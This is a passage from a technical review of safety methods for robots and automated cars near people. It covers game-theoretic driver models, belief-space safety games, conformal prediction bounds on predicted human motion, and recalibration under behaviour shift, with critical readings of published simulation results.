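A model in which other people ignore the robot fails for a car merging into a roundabout, much as it does in the corridor. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a game between the two drivers. One driver, the leader, chooses a path knowing that the other, the follower, will choose the best response to it. Unlike the pursuit game behind the Isaacs equation, this game gives each driver their own goals, such as making progress, staying comfortable and avoiding a crash.

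The human driver may be leading or following, or the game may not describe them at all, so the automated car keeps a joint belief over the two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). It uses this belief to compute the probability of each path the human might take over the next two seconds, and discards paths with a probability below 0.001. The strongest and weakest acceleration and the sharpest steering in the remaining paths become the limits on the human's actions in the pursuit game, which the safety filter solves as before.

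If the human slows down to let the car in, belief shifts towards "follower" with a high β, the limits tighten, and the filter lets the car merge. If the human ignores the car and drives on at a constant speed, no role explains this well, so belief shifts to the lowest β. Nearly every path then stays above the threshold, and the limits return to the full worst case.

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each kind of driver in two settings. The table gives the rate at which the filter overrode the planner:

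| Simulated human driver | Roundabout, worst-case filter | Roundabout, adaptive filter | Highway, worst-case filter | Highway, adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, does not play | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these tests produced a collision, though 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The drop in overrides is large for drivers who fit the model and almost disappears for the distracted driver, as it should.

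Two further tests show that the method needs both of its parts. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence term, so that the car always relied on the game, it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. When they kept the confidence term but used a model in which people ignore the car, it had no collisions. But its override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7, slightly above the worst-case filter's, because the car kept mistaking cooperation for a failure of its model.

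They also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real drivers, treating one car in each pair as automated. The adaptive filter flagged far fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case filter did. It still flagged some, and so did a version that set the limits in hindsight from what the human driver actually did. People evidently accept smaller margins than a pursuit game allows, even when the game's limits are correct.

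### Putting the belief into the safety calculation

The filter of Tian and colleagues updates its limits after every observation, but each time it solves the pursuit game as if the new limits would last. This can make the filter too cautious, because it ignores the information that later observations will provide. It can also make the filter not cautious enough. If the robot in the narrow corridor is 2 metres from the person when it raises its estimate of their top speed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, the safe set becomes empty and the earlier proof no longer guarantees safety.

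*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by including the belief in the game. The state becomes z = (x, b), where x is the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, and b is the robot's belief about the person's type. A type θ could be a class, such as pedestrian or Segway rider, or a destination, and each type has a known set of possible actions U(θ). One step of the joint system, F, moves the robot and the person and updates the belief from what the robot has just observed.

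At each state, the filter guards only against types that are still plausible. The inferred action bound is

Û(z) = all actions in U(θ) for every type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold set by the designer. The Isaacs equation then becomes

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in Û(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) }.

As before, g is the safety margin, u is the robot's action and d is the person's.

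In the corridor, the types might be a stroller who approaches at up to 0.5 metres per second and a hurrier who approaches at up to 1.5, with a threshold of 20%. If belief in the hurrier is 15%, the filter allows for only 0.5 metres per second in the next step. But if the person then approaches at the full 0.5, belief in the hurrier may rise above 20%, and the filter must then allow for 1.5. The calculation includes this branch, so a state counts as safe only if the robot could still stay safe after its belief changes. The filter never rules out a type permanently. With a threshold of zero, it is the same as the ordinary worst-case filter.

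The opponent in this game can gain by deceiving the robot, behaving ambiguously until the robot has committed itself and then doing what the robot has stopped guarding against. In one simulated crossing, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for more than four seconds to hide which they were. The car steered left, which drew the person into a movement that gave them away as a pedestrian. A pedestrian could not get back quickly enough to block the car, so it turned right and passed in front of them. This manoeuvre came from solving a game in which information affects safety, and was not programmed in advance.

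The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. At every moment, the person's next action must belong to at least one type that the robot gives a probability of at least ε. If this holds and the equation is solved exactly, the robot can stay safe starting from any state where V is at least zero.

The robot's beliefs do not limit what people do, so the hypothesis is plausible only where people give some warning before they change their behaviour. Someone about to cross a road usually walks to the kerb first, which gives the robot time to raise its belief that they will cross, but a person who hears an alarm and starts to run gives no warning. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the inference on a large dataset, which would show how often people's past behaviour had violated the hypothesis.

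### When inference excludes the true action

Hu and colleagues first tested a version with five variables, small enough to solve accurately on a grid. In 1,000 simulated crossings where the hypothesis held, neither the belief-space filter nor a worst-case filter had any failures, but the belief-space filter was faster, averaging 4.73 seconds compared with 6.27. A car that guarded only against the most likely type was slightly faster still, at 4.49 seconds, but failed in 11% of crossings.

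They then let the simulated person take actions from types with a probability as low as 5%, while keeping the filter's threshold at 20%. The belief-space filter failed in 3.3% of crossings, and the worst-case filter still had no failures. Since the grid solution was accurate, these failures must come almost entirely from the broken hypothesis.

The full simulation has 18 variables. Seven are physical, two represent the belief about whether the person is on foot or on a Segway, and nine represent the belief about where they are going. Neural networks approximate the solution. Hu's 2026 paper reports 1,000 trials against an adversarial opponent, in which the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3% and completed the task in 99.8%. A filter that used only physical positions and speeds was safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%.

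The later completion figures, including the 99.8%, seem to exclude only the trials that ran out of time, and so to count collisions as completed crossings. The 2023 paper gives matching failure rates, and reports that 5.9% of trials with the belief-space filter and 84.6% with the physical one either failed or ran out of time. The car therefore crossed safely and on time in about 94% of trials with the belief-space filter and 15% with the physical one, an even larger advantage than in the published pair of numbers.

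The 2023 paper also covers other kinds of simulated people:

| Simulated person | Physical filter: failed | Physical filter: failed or timed out | Belief-space filter: failed | Belief-space filter: failed or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, stays within the inferred bound | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Deceptive, may break the bound | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial, does not exploit the belief | 7.4% | 81.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
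| Heads for a goal with some noise | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The second row matters most to anyone relying on the guarantee. When the opponent can break the hypothesis, the belief-space filter fails in more than a third of trials, over four times as often as the physical filter. The belief-space filter fails in one of every 200 trials against a person who simply walks somewhere.

The physical filter's results are harder to interpret. It guards against every type, so it ought to be the safest, as it was on the grid. Its failure rate also falls from 22.3% to 8.1% when the deceptive opponent gains more freedom, which could not happen if that opponent were playing the worst case. The filters and opponents in this simulation are neural networks trained against each other, and none of them plays perfectly.

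Hu and colleagues also describe a run where the filter recovers from a bad start. The car begins with 92% belief that the person will not cross, but the person does cross and later reverses direction in a way that contradicts the hypothesis. The car's belief adjusts quickly, the filter considers the discarded destinations again, and the car gets past safely. A car that discards unlikely destinations permanently collides with the person at 6.7 seconds, and the worst-case filter stops the car until time runs out. This is only one run, and the 36.4% in the table better indicates how often such recoveries fail.

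The belief can also come from a large neural predictor. In another simulation, Hu and colleagues used one that proposes 64 possible paths for an oncoming car. The filter ignored paths with a probability below 5% and allowed for some deviation from the rest. They found that small changes in the other car's driving could shift the predictions sharply and quickly, which an adversary could exploit. A planner that only replanned on the latest prediction crashed in every test in that setting, but the tests covered a single intersection.

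### Certifying the filter where inference works

Nobody can prove that the inference hypothesis holds for real people, and the neural filter isn't an exact solution. Hu therefore stops assuming the hypothesis holds and uses Lin and Bansal's sampling test to measure how often the whole system fails. He drew 20,000 random starting states from the learned safe set and simulated ten seconds from each, and the car failed 438 times. The test certifies with 99.999% confidence that the car stays safe from at least 97.34% of starting states.

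Most failures occurred in the few runs where the person did something outside the inferred bound. This happened in 475 of the 20,000 runs, and 338 of those ended in failure. The remaining 19,525 runs had only 100 failures, about 0.5%. A designer could reduce the failures by requiring a larger safety margin everywhere, but raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level only to 98.7% and excluded many states in which the car would have been safe.

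Hu instead restricts the filter to a trusted inference region, the set of starting states from which the robot's inference is likely to work. He trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether the person's actions would stay within the inferred bound for the whole ten seconds. It rejected 4.67% of starts and was wrong in 0.92% of cases. When he repeated the test with 20,000 starts from the trusted region, there were 107 failures, which certifies a success rate of at least 99.21%. The inference had been wrong in 101 of them, so the neural approximation accounts for at most six.

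The certificate does not cover the rejected starts, so the car needs another way to handle them. Hu suggests handing control back to a human driver or switching to a more cautious filter, if one is certified for that state. The system's safety then also depends on how quickly the driver takes over or on the second filter. The car checks the region only once, at the start of an encounter. If the encounter may last longer than ten seconds, the car has to repeat the check during the encounter.

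Both percentages apply to one fixed simulated opponent and require new encounters to resemble the sampled ones, a condition related to exchangeability. Hu expects a less aggressive person to cause no more failures than this opponent, which learned to exploit the car's weaknesses. That is probably true of aggression, but the filter fails mainly when people act in ways it did not predict, and a person can do that without hostility, for example by dropping their keys and turning back into the road. The classifier also learned to identify inference failures from simulated encounters, so it may not recognise those that occur with real people.

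## Putting error bounds on learned predictions of people

A neural network can predict where a person in a corridor will be in two seconds, but it usually outputs a single point with no reliable indication of how far off it may be. Even when a network outputs a spread, the spread comes from the same training as the prediction and may be wrong in the same situations. Conformal prediction measures the predictor's errors on recordings that were not used to train it. The method works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

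### From recorded errors to a safety distance

Suppose the hospital has recorded 99 people walking along the corridor and kept the recordings out of the predictor's training data. Engineers run the predictor on each recording and measure the distance between the person's predicted and actual positions two seconds later. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a 5% chance of being wrong, they take the 95th, which might be 0.6 metres. To keep 1 metre from the next person, the robot stays 1.6 metres from that person's predicted position.

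With k recordings and a failure allowance of δ, the rank of the error to use is

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 recordings and 5%, this is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The added 1 stands for the next person. If their error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

The formula also requires a minimum number of recordings. With 18, the engineers would need the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any finite distance. With 19, they can use the largest error. For a failure allowance of 1%, they need at least 99 recordings.

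The 95% is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as over people. A different set of 99 recordings would give a different distance, and about one set in ten would give one that covers fewer than 92% of later encounters. To be 99% confident that the distance from this particular set covers at least 95%, the engineers would have to use the largest of the 99 errors. This is why Hu's certificate has two percentages, one for the success rate and one for the confidence in it.

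The ranking argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded encounters and the new one are equally probable in any order, so nothing distinguishes the new one in advance. Independent encounters drawn from the same population are exchangeable. This condition is slightly weaker than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card affects what the next can be.

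The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. The hospital may have recorded on weekday afternoons but run the robot at night. The 99 recordings may be short clips of only five people, so their prediction errors resemble one another. The robot's own behaviour can also break the assumption, if people act differently around a faster robot than they did in the recordings. The calculation would not reveal any of these problems, because it produces a distance from any 99 numbers.

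### Putting the region into a planner

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use these distances in a model predictive controller, a planner that computes a path several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. For each future step τ, the planner must satisfy

‖x_τ − ŷ_τ‖ ≥ r + C_τ,

where x_τ is the robot's planned position, ŷ_τ is the person's predicted position, r is the distance to keep and C_τ is the conformal distance for that step. C_τ usually grows with τ because predictions get worse further ahead. If several people are present, each recording's score is the largest error among them, so one distance covers everybody at once. Lindemann and colleagues leave scenes with a varying number of people to later work.

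The guarantee has to hold for a whole mission of T steps, so each step is allowed a δ/T chance of failure, where δ is the total for the mission. For 20 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.25%. The total chance of failure then cannot exceed 5%, however the failures are related, but with so small an allowance per step the engineers need at least 399 recordings. The proof also depends on the assumption that the planner finds a valid path at every step.

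In the first test, three simulated pedestrians walked near a robot for 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. The predicted regions were set using distances from 2,000 calibration recordings, and the pedestrians stayed within all of them in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%). The guarantee required only 95%, so the regions were larger than necessary. Dividing the allowance by T treats failures at different steps as if they never coincided, but a person who leaves the predicted region at one step is often outside it at the next.

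The second test put a self-driving car at a simulated intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close in one of 100 runs, which Lindemann and colleagues describe as confirming their theorem. However, the runs did not meet the theorem's conditions. Each lasted 60 planning steps, but the researchers had too few recordings to divide the 5% among all 60, so they divided it among 30, and the bound for a full run would have been 10%. They also used the smallest of the distances calculated for different moments, and let the planner relax the constraint. One failure in 100 is a good result for the modified method, though it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The pedestrians walked to random destinations at random speeds, so the test provides no evidence about how well the regions would cover real people.

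### Safe at each step or for the whole encounter

The same per-step guarantee is consistent with very different failure rates over a whole encounter, depending on how failures at different steps are related. Suppose an encounter has 80 steps, which is eight seconds at ten decisions a second, with a 99% guarantee at each step. If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of an encounter without a failure is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. In the worst case, no encounter contains more than one failure, so the failures are spread over 80 × 1% = 80% of encounters and only 20% are free of them. In the best case, all the failures fall in the same 1% of encounters, and the other 99% have none.

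Dividing the allowance solves this, but it takes a lot of data. A 5% limit over 80 steps leaves 0.0625% for each step, which requires at least 1,599 recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a cheaper way, which is to score each recording by its largest error at any moment:

s = max over t of ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖,

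where y_t is the person's actual position. The 95th smallest of 99 such scores is the radius of a tube around the predicted path, and the next person stays inside the tube for the whole encounter with a probability of at least 95%. Nineteen recordings are enough for a finite radius. The tube is as wide in the first tenth of a second as in the eighth second, even though the early predictions are nearly exact. A designer could narrow the early part by dividing each error by the typical error that far ahead, as long as the typical errors come from separate recordings.

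Hu similarly scores each simulated drive by its smallest safety margin, so the certified success rates apply to the full ten seconds.

### Adjusting the distance as errors come in

A fixed set of recordings cannot account for people whose behaviour has changed since. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, let the robot recalibrate during the encounter, using its recent errors in predicting this particular person or object. After each step, the robot checks whether its last region contained the actual position and updates its working allowance a:

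aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η·(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target failure rate, η is a learning rate, and eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The robot then uses aₜ₊₁ in place of δ to choose the rank of the error.

With a target of 5% and a learning rate of 0.05, a correct prediction raises the allowance by 0.25 percentage points and a miss lowers it by 4.75. Starting from 5%, one miss reduces the allowance to 0.25% and a second makes it negative. No finite distance has a negative failure rate, so Dixit and colleagues then return the robot to the worst-case assumption, using the largest error physically possible in one step.

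Over T steps, the average coverage is at least

1 − δ − (a₀ + η)/(T·η),

where a₀ is the starting allowance. For 80 steps and the values above, this is 92.5%. The bound needs no exchangeability and holds even against somebody who is trying to fool the robot, because it follows from the update rule alone. It depends heavily on the learning rate, though. At 0.005, the guaranteed average over 80 steps is about 81%, and the robot could miss eleven times in a row, for more than a second, before it returned to the worst case. Dixit and colleagues run ten learning rates in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and weight them by recent performance.

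The robot gives up any guarantee about a particular moment. Its predictions can be correct in 95% of the steps of an 80-step encounter if it predicts correctly for the 76 steps in which the person walks straight and misses the four in which they turn towards it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list such time-averaged guarantees as a drawback of adaptive methods, and it seems a serious one for collision avoidance. The theorem also covers only predictions one step ahead. The robot must wait two seconds to check a two-second prediction, so its longer-range regions always depend on somewhat old errors.

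Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each setting. These are the results for a target failure rate of 5%:

| Way of estimating the error | Throws where the planner found a path | Frisbee avoided, when it did | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| Earlier method by some of the same researchers | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
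| Bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

The adaptive drone made smaller detours, but it failed to find a path on almost one in five throws. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the regions suddenly changing size when the learning rate is too large, and suggest a backup controller for these cases. A frisbee's flight is also easier to learn from than a person's walk, because a person can decide to turn round.

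*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds discrete safety filters, called shields, from the same regions while the robot is running. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the machine cannot observe the state directly.) The actions a shield permits therefore depend on regions whose coverage holds only on average.

### Calibrating the safety calculation itself

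These methods treat every half-metre error alike, whatever its direction, but an error along the line between the robot and the person usually matters more than one across it. Gonzales and colleagues therefore calibrate the barrier condition instead of the predicted position. This condition requires B, the margin's rate of change plus the fastest rate at which it may shrink, to be at least zero. The robot does not know what the person will do next, so it can only compute an estimate, B̂, from their predicted motion.

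Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss, where ordinary conformal prediction limits the probability of a miss. The loss here is the amount by which the error in B exceeds a margin λ:

L(λ) = max{0, |B − B̂| − λ}.

The engineers simulate encounters and choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss, plus a correction for the limited sample, below a threshold α. Steps within one encounter are not exchangeable, so the calculation gives later steps more weight. Because of the absolute value, overestimating the danger also counts as an error, which can make λ larger than safety requires.

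The theorem covers the next step. If the robot is in a safe state and takes an action for which

B̂ ≥ λ + ε, with ε = (α + β)/γ,

then it is still safe one step later with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The term β allows for the lack of exchangeability. Gonzales and colleagues expect it to be small when behaviour changes gradually, but acknowledge that it is difficult to compute. The theorem also assumes that the error in B is bounded, that the motion is smooth, and that the robot and the person each hold their action constant within a step. The proof relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. If the average loss is at most α + β, the loss exceeds ε with a probability of at most (α + β)/ε, which equals γ.

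The published settings do not fit this theorem. Gonzales and colleagues use an α of 0.01 throughout and write that this roughly corresponds to a γ of 0.99. But γ is the permitted chance of failure, so a γ of 0.99 guarantees safety with a probability of only 1%. They refer elsewhere to a 99% guarantee, so they presumably mean 0.01. With that γ, ε is at least 1 even if β is zero.

An ε of 1 would noticeably change the robot's behaviour. In the head-on test, the safety margin is the squared distance between the robot and the person minus 1 square metre. Ignoring λ and the correction for time steps, the barrier condition permits a closing speed of 0.75 metres per second when the two are 2 metres apart. With an ε of 1, it permits only 0.5, and the robot must stop 1.4 metres, rather than 1 metre, from somebody standing still. The published online algorithm does not add ε, so the simulations probably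 used a less cautious filter than the one in the theorem.

Part of the problem is that α measures an average excess error but is easily mistaken for a probability. A simpler loss, equal to 1 when the error exceeds λ and 0 otherwise, would make α a probability and remove the need for ε. The engineers could then set α to 0.01 and get the 99% directly, apart from β.

### What happened in the simulated crowds

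Gonzales and colleagues compared two versions of their filter with a plain barrier filter that ignores uncertainty about people. One version uses a fixed λ. In the other, a small neural network adjusts λ at each step based on the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them, the predicted barrier value and the time. The crowd results combine five scenarios with 100 runs each, and the head-on results come from 100 runs in which a person passes on a randomly chosen side.

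| Setting | Method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Plain barrier filter | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd | Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd | Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Crowd | Sampling planner without a guarantee | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| Head-on | Plain barrier filter | 16.0% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Head-on | Fixed margin | 0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
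| Head-on | Adaptive margin | 2.0% | 15.0% | 78.0% |

The adaptive filter reduced collisions in the crowd from 194 to 15 in 500 runs, a difference too large to be explained by chance, and the robot still usually reached its goal. The fixed margin made the robot so cautious that it mostly failed to arrive, which is the problem the adaptive filter was meant to fix. The robot also collided more often in the crowd with the fixed margin than with the adaptive filter.

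A safety violation means that the robot broke the barrier constraint, whether or not it hit anybody. Gonzales and colleagues do not state whether the violation rate is a share of runs or of time steps. It is very probably a share of runs, because every value in the table corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 500 or 100. If so, the robot with the adaptive filter broke the constraint at least once in more than half of the crowd runs.

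A 99% guarantee per step would allow violations in about that many runs. The head-on runs last 80 steps, and a 1% failure rate over 80 independent steps produces at least one failure in 55% of runs. If the crowd runs are equally long, 53.2% is just under this. But violations probably last for several steps. If each affected run had an average of five violating steps, the rate per step would be 3.3%, well above the 1% target. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot does not quite meet the 99% because the network's estimates of λ are imperfect, and that they therefore cannot fully guarantee its safety in practice. The theorem also requires a safe starting state, so once the robot has come within the 1-metre safety radius, the guarantee does not apply again until it is back outside.

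The crowd simulation probably favours the filter, because the robot seems to predict the crowd's movements with the same model that generates them, which was trained on recordings of real pedestrians. In a hospital, the predictions would match people's movements less closely. Gonzales and colleagues expect both versions of the filter to perform worse under such a distribution shift, since the predictor, the margins and the network that adjusts the margins all come from data collected beforehand.

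### Who is in the other 5%

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for the population as a whole, so the errors may be concentrated in one group. Suppose that 4% of the people in the corridor are children. If the regions cover 97% of adults but only 47% of children, overall coverage is still 95%. A gap like this could occur whenever a group is rare in the predictor's training data and moves differently from the majority. Wheelchair users, for example, may turn and stop in ways that seldom appear in data collected from people walking.

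The engineers could calibrate each group separately, since the ranking argument works within a group if its members are exchangeable. But if children make up 4% of the population, a set of 99 recordings would contain only about four of them, and a finite 95% bound needs at least 19. The hospital would have to record about 475 people to get that many. The robot would also have to recognise which group each person belongs to, and it would use the wrong distance for a child it mistook for a short adult. Using the largest of the groups' distances for everybody would avoid that mistake but make the robot more conservative around most people.

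Separate calibration does not work for groups that the robot can identify only afterwards. Of the 99 people in the corridor recordings, perhaps five turned suddenly into a doorway. If the engineers set the region's size using the 95th smallest error, four recordings fall outside it, and all four could be of people who turned. The region would cover nearly everyone who walked straight on but miss four in five of those who turned across the robot's path. The robot cannot use a larger distance just for people who are about to turn, because it cannot identify them in advance. The engineers could lower the failure allowance for everybody, or check coverage separately for sudden turns and rely on the robot's brakes where the predictions are poor.

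## Allowing for people who respond to the machine

The 0.6-metre error bound for the hospital corridor came from 99 people who met the robot while it was driving in a particular way. Suppose it kept close to one wall during those recordings, so people walked past in a straight line. Because the bound is so small, the planner now takes a more direct route down the middle, and people step aside to let the robot through. The predictor does not account for this, so its errors grow, and 0.6 metres no longer covers 95% of people. The engineers could record another 99 people and recalculate the bound, but the planner would then choose a different route and people would respond to that route.

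Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The robot's plan depends on how it expects people to move, and their movement depends on the plan. The robot can therefore cause this distribution shift even if the staff, visitors and time of day stay the same.

### Carrying a safety distance over to the next plan

Their method starts with a safety radius wide enough to hold for any plan the robot might follow, and adjusts it in rounds called episodes. In each episode the robot repeats one planned drive many times, and the engineers record how far people stray from their predicted paths. They calculate a radius q from these errors, much as in ordinary conformal prediction. This radius is valid for the plan the robot has just driven. For the next plan, they add the most that the change of plan could alter anybody's path:

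r′ = q + β·‖π′ − π‖.

Here π is the old sequence of control inputs, π′ is the new one, and ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest difference between them at any step. The response bound β is the furthest a person's path can shift for each unit of control change. Suppose the measured radius is 0.8 metres, the response bound is 0.4 metres per unit, and the plan changes by at most 0.5 units. The new radius is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 metre. The change of plan can shift a person's path by at most 0.2 metres, so someone who would have stayed within 0.8 metres of the prediction under the old plan will stay within 1.0 metre of it under the new one.

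The planner needs the new radius to compute the new plan, but the formula needs the new plan to compute the radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that is large enough for the plan it produces, which means running the planner for every radius tried. A cheaper one assumes that each metre of change in the radius alters the plan by at most L units. Multiplying L by β gives a gain κ, and if q is no larger than the current radius r, the update becomes

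r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

If L is 0.5 units per metre and κ is 0.2, a current radius of 2 metres and a measurement of 0.8 metres give a new radius of (0.8 + 0.4)/1.2 = 1.0 metre, as before. If the next measurement is also 0.8 metres, the radius falls to 0.83 metres. When people stray further than the current radius, a similar formula gives a new radius larger than the measurement. For example, a measurement of 1.2 metres would raise the radius from 1.0 to 1.25 metres.

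If the starting radius and the response bound are valid and the planner can find a path, each new plan keeps the chance of a safety violation below the chosen limit, even before the radius settles. Like Hu's certificate, the guarantee has a confidence level. At 95% confidence, each episode needs at least 150 runs for a 10% limit and 600 for a 5% limit. That confidence applies to each update separately, so 20 independent updates would all be valid only about 36% of the time.

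Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that the radius settles if κ is below one third and each episode has enough data. When κ is 0.2, the largest possible distance between the current radius and the final one halves with every update, apart from sampling error.

### Simulated pedestrians, drones and robot teams

In the first test, a simulated pedestrian moves away from a car, and moves faster the closer the car comes. The predictor deliberately leaves out this reaction. With 1,000 runs per episode and a 90% target, the radius settled near 0.78 metres. The pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region, and the car kept its distance, at least as often as required.

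Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also tried recalibrating after each episode without the response term, and coverage dropped almost to zero in the early episodes. This is probably because the car stays far away while the radius is wide, so the pedestrian hardly reacts and the errors look small. The next plan then brings the car much closer, and the pedestrian moves out of the predicted region. Coverage recovered once the radius stopped changing. Methods that measured the errors only once produced radii of about 0.54 metres and also had almost no coverage. Leaving the region did not necessarily mean a collision here, because this pedestrian always moves away from the car, whereas a real one might try to hurry across in front of it.

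In the second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius started at 8 metres, fell to 3.82 after one update and was about 1 metre by the fifth. All the flights were safe, but so were those with the three simpler methods, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The test therefore shows that the method can make a machine less cautious among cooperative neighbours, but it doesn't show that the response term prevents collisions. The radius settled even though the gain, 0.6, was too high for the convergence proof to apply.

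Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extend the idea to teams of ground and aerial robots in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. In their simulated formation flights, leaving out the response term lowered coverage below the 90% target, and fewer robots avoided every obstacle after the first update. They could derive conditions for bounding the response because engineers had programmed every robot on the team, but no one knows the exact rules behind a pedestrian's decisions.

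### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use no response term. They calibrate, deploy the robot with the new safety distances, record how the others respond, and repeat these steps until the distances stop changing. To keep the changes gradual, they move the distances only 80% or 90% of the way to each new measurement. The safety guarantee applies only once the distances have stopped changing.

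The robot therefore has no guarantee while its distances are still changing. It also starts with no allowance for prediction errors, and in the tests with two agents, robots without one collided in 43% of runs. Starting this way is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital, where engineers would need a safe starting point like the wide radius that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use.

The final results were better. This table compares a single calibration with two versions of the repeated scheme. The "missed" column gives the share of predictions whose region did not contain the other agent, with the permitted share in brackets.

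| Agents | Method | Missed | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Calibrated once | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated calibration | 12.35% (15%) | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three | Calibrated once | 40.4% (10%) | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeated calibration | 11.03% (10%) | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 97.0% |

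The shift can make a single calibration too cautious or not cautious enough. With two agents, the regions were much larger than necessary, and the robots sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three, the regions missed four times as often as allowed, which shows that other agents' reactions do not always make an encounter safer.

Binny and Dixit report that success improved by up to 9.6%, a relative gain from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. This required retraining the predictor as well as repeating the calibration. With three agents, repeated calibration alone did slightly worse than calibrating once. Its distances also began to change again when the researchers continued past the stopping point, so they conclude that this end point was unstable.

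Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, consider other shifts, which come from changes in the surroundings that the robot can measure, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for the conditions the robot currently observes, and calibrate on those errors. They add a margin to allow for differences between the synthetic errors and real ones. In a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, they trained the model on five of ten conditions, and the regions with the margin met the 90% target in all ten. Each planning step took up to half a second, compared with 42 milliseconds without the generated data.

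A hospital could use this method to prepare for night-time traffic while recording fewer people at night, though it would still need some real recordings to set the margin. The method does not cover how people react to the robot, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

### Can anyone bound a person's response?

The response bound depends on a Lipschitz assumption that a change in the machine's movement can alter a person's next position at most in proportion to the size of the change. Small effects add up over the encounter, because a person who has moved slightly also reacts slightly differently at the next step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for the total and acknowledge that it grows exponentially with the length of the encounter.

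For their own simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a response bound of about 190 metres for every 1 metre per second of change in the car's speed, even if the car and pedestrian never come within 0.8 metres of each other. The encounter lasts five seconds and the pedestrian's reaction never exceeds 1 metre per second, so the car cannot change the pedestrian's path by more than 10 metres. The bound is valid but too loose for any planner to use.

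They suggest estimating the bound from data instead. The engineers would try a range of radii, record the resulting plans and paths, and use the steepest change between any two samples as the bound. This slightly lowers confidence in the guarantee and works only if the response is smooth enough for the samples to reveal its steepest part.

Decisions about crossing a road change abruptly. Suppose a pedestrian crosses only if an approaching car is at least four seconds away. When the car is 40 metres away, they wait if it is travelling at 10.1 metres per second but cross if it is travelling at 9.9. This difference of 0.2 metres per second puts the pedestrian's two possible positions about 4.2 metres apart after three seconds, or 21 metres for each metre per second of difference in the car's speed. Engineers who tested only speeds of 9 and 11 would calculate 2.1, a tenth of that. Testing speeds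 ever closer to 10, on either side, would raise the estimate without limit.

The bound also compares what one person, with the same intentions, would do under two different robot plans. Engineers can observe only one of the two responses. They could repeat the encounter with the same person, but that person would then have seen the robot before.

Binny and Dixit's proof bounds the change across the whole population, which might seem easier because only a few people are on the verge of changing their minds at any moment. They assume that the calibrated distance changes at most in proportion to the average change in people's paths, and argue that under mild conditions the ratio is at most one. But a small minority can break this assumption. Suppose 4% of people in the corridor turn across the robot's path, with an error of 4 metres each, and slowing the robot slightly raises the share to 6%.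 People's paths change by only 0.08 metres on average, but the distance that covers 95% of people rises from 0.6 metres to 4, an increase more than 40 times the average change.

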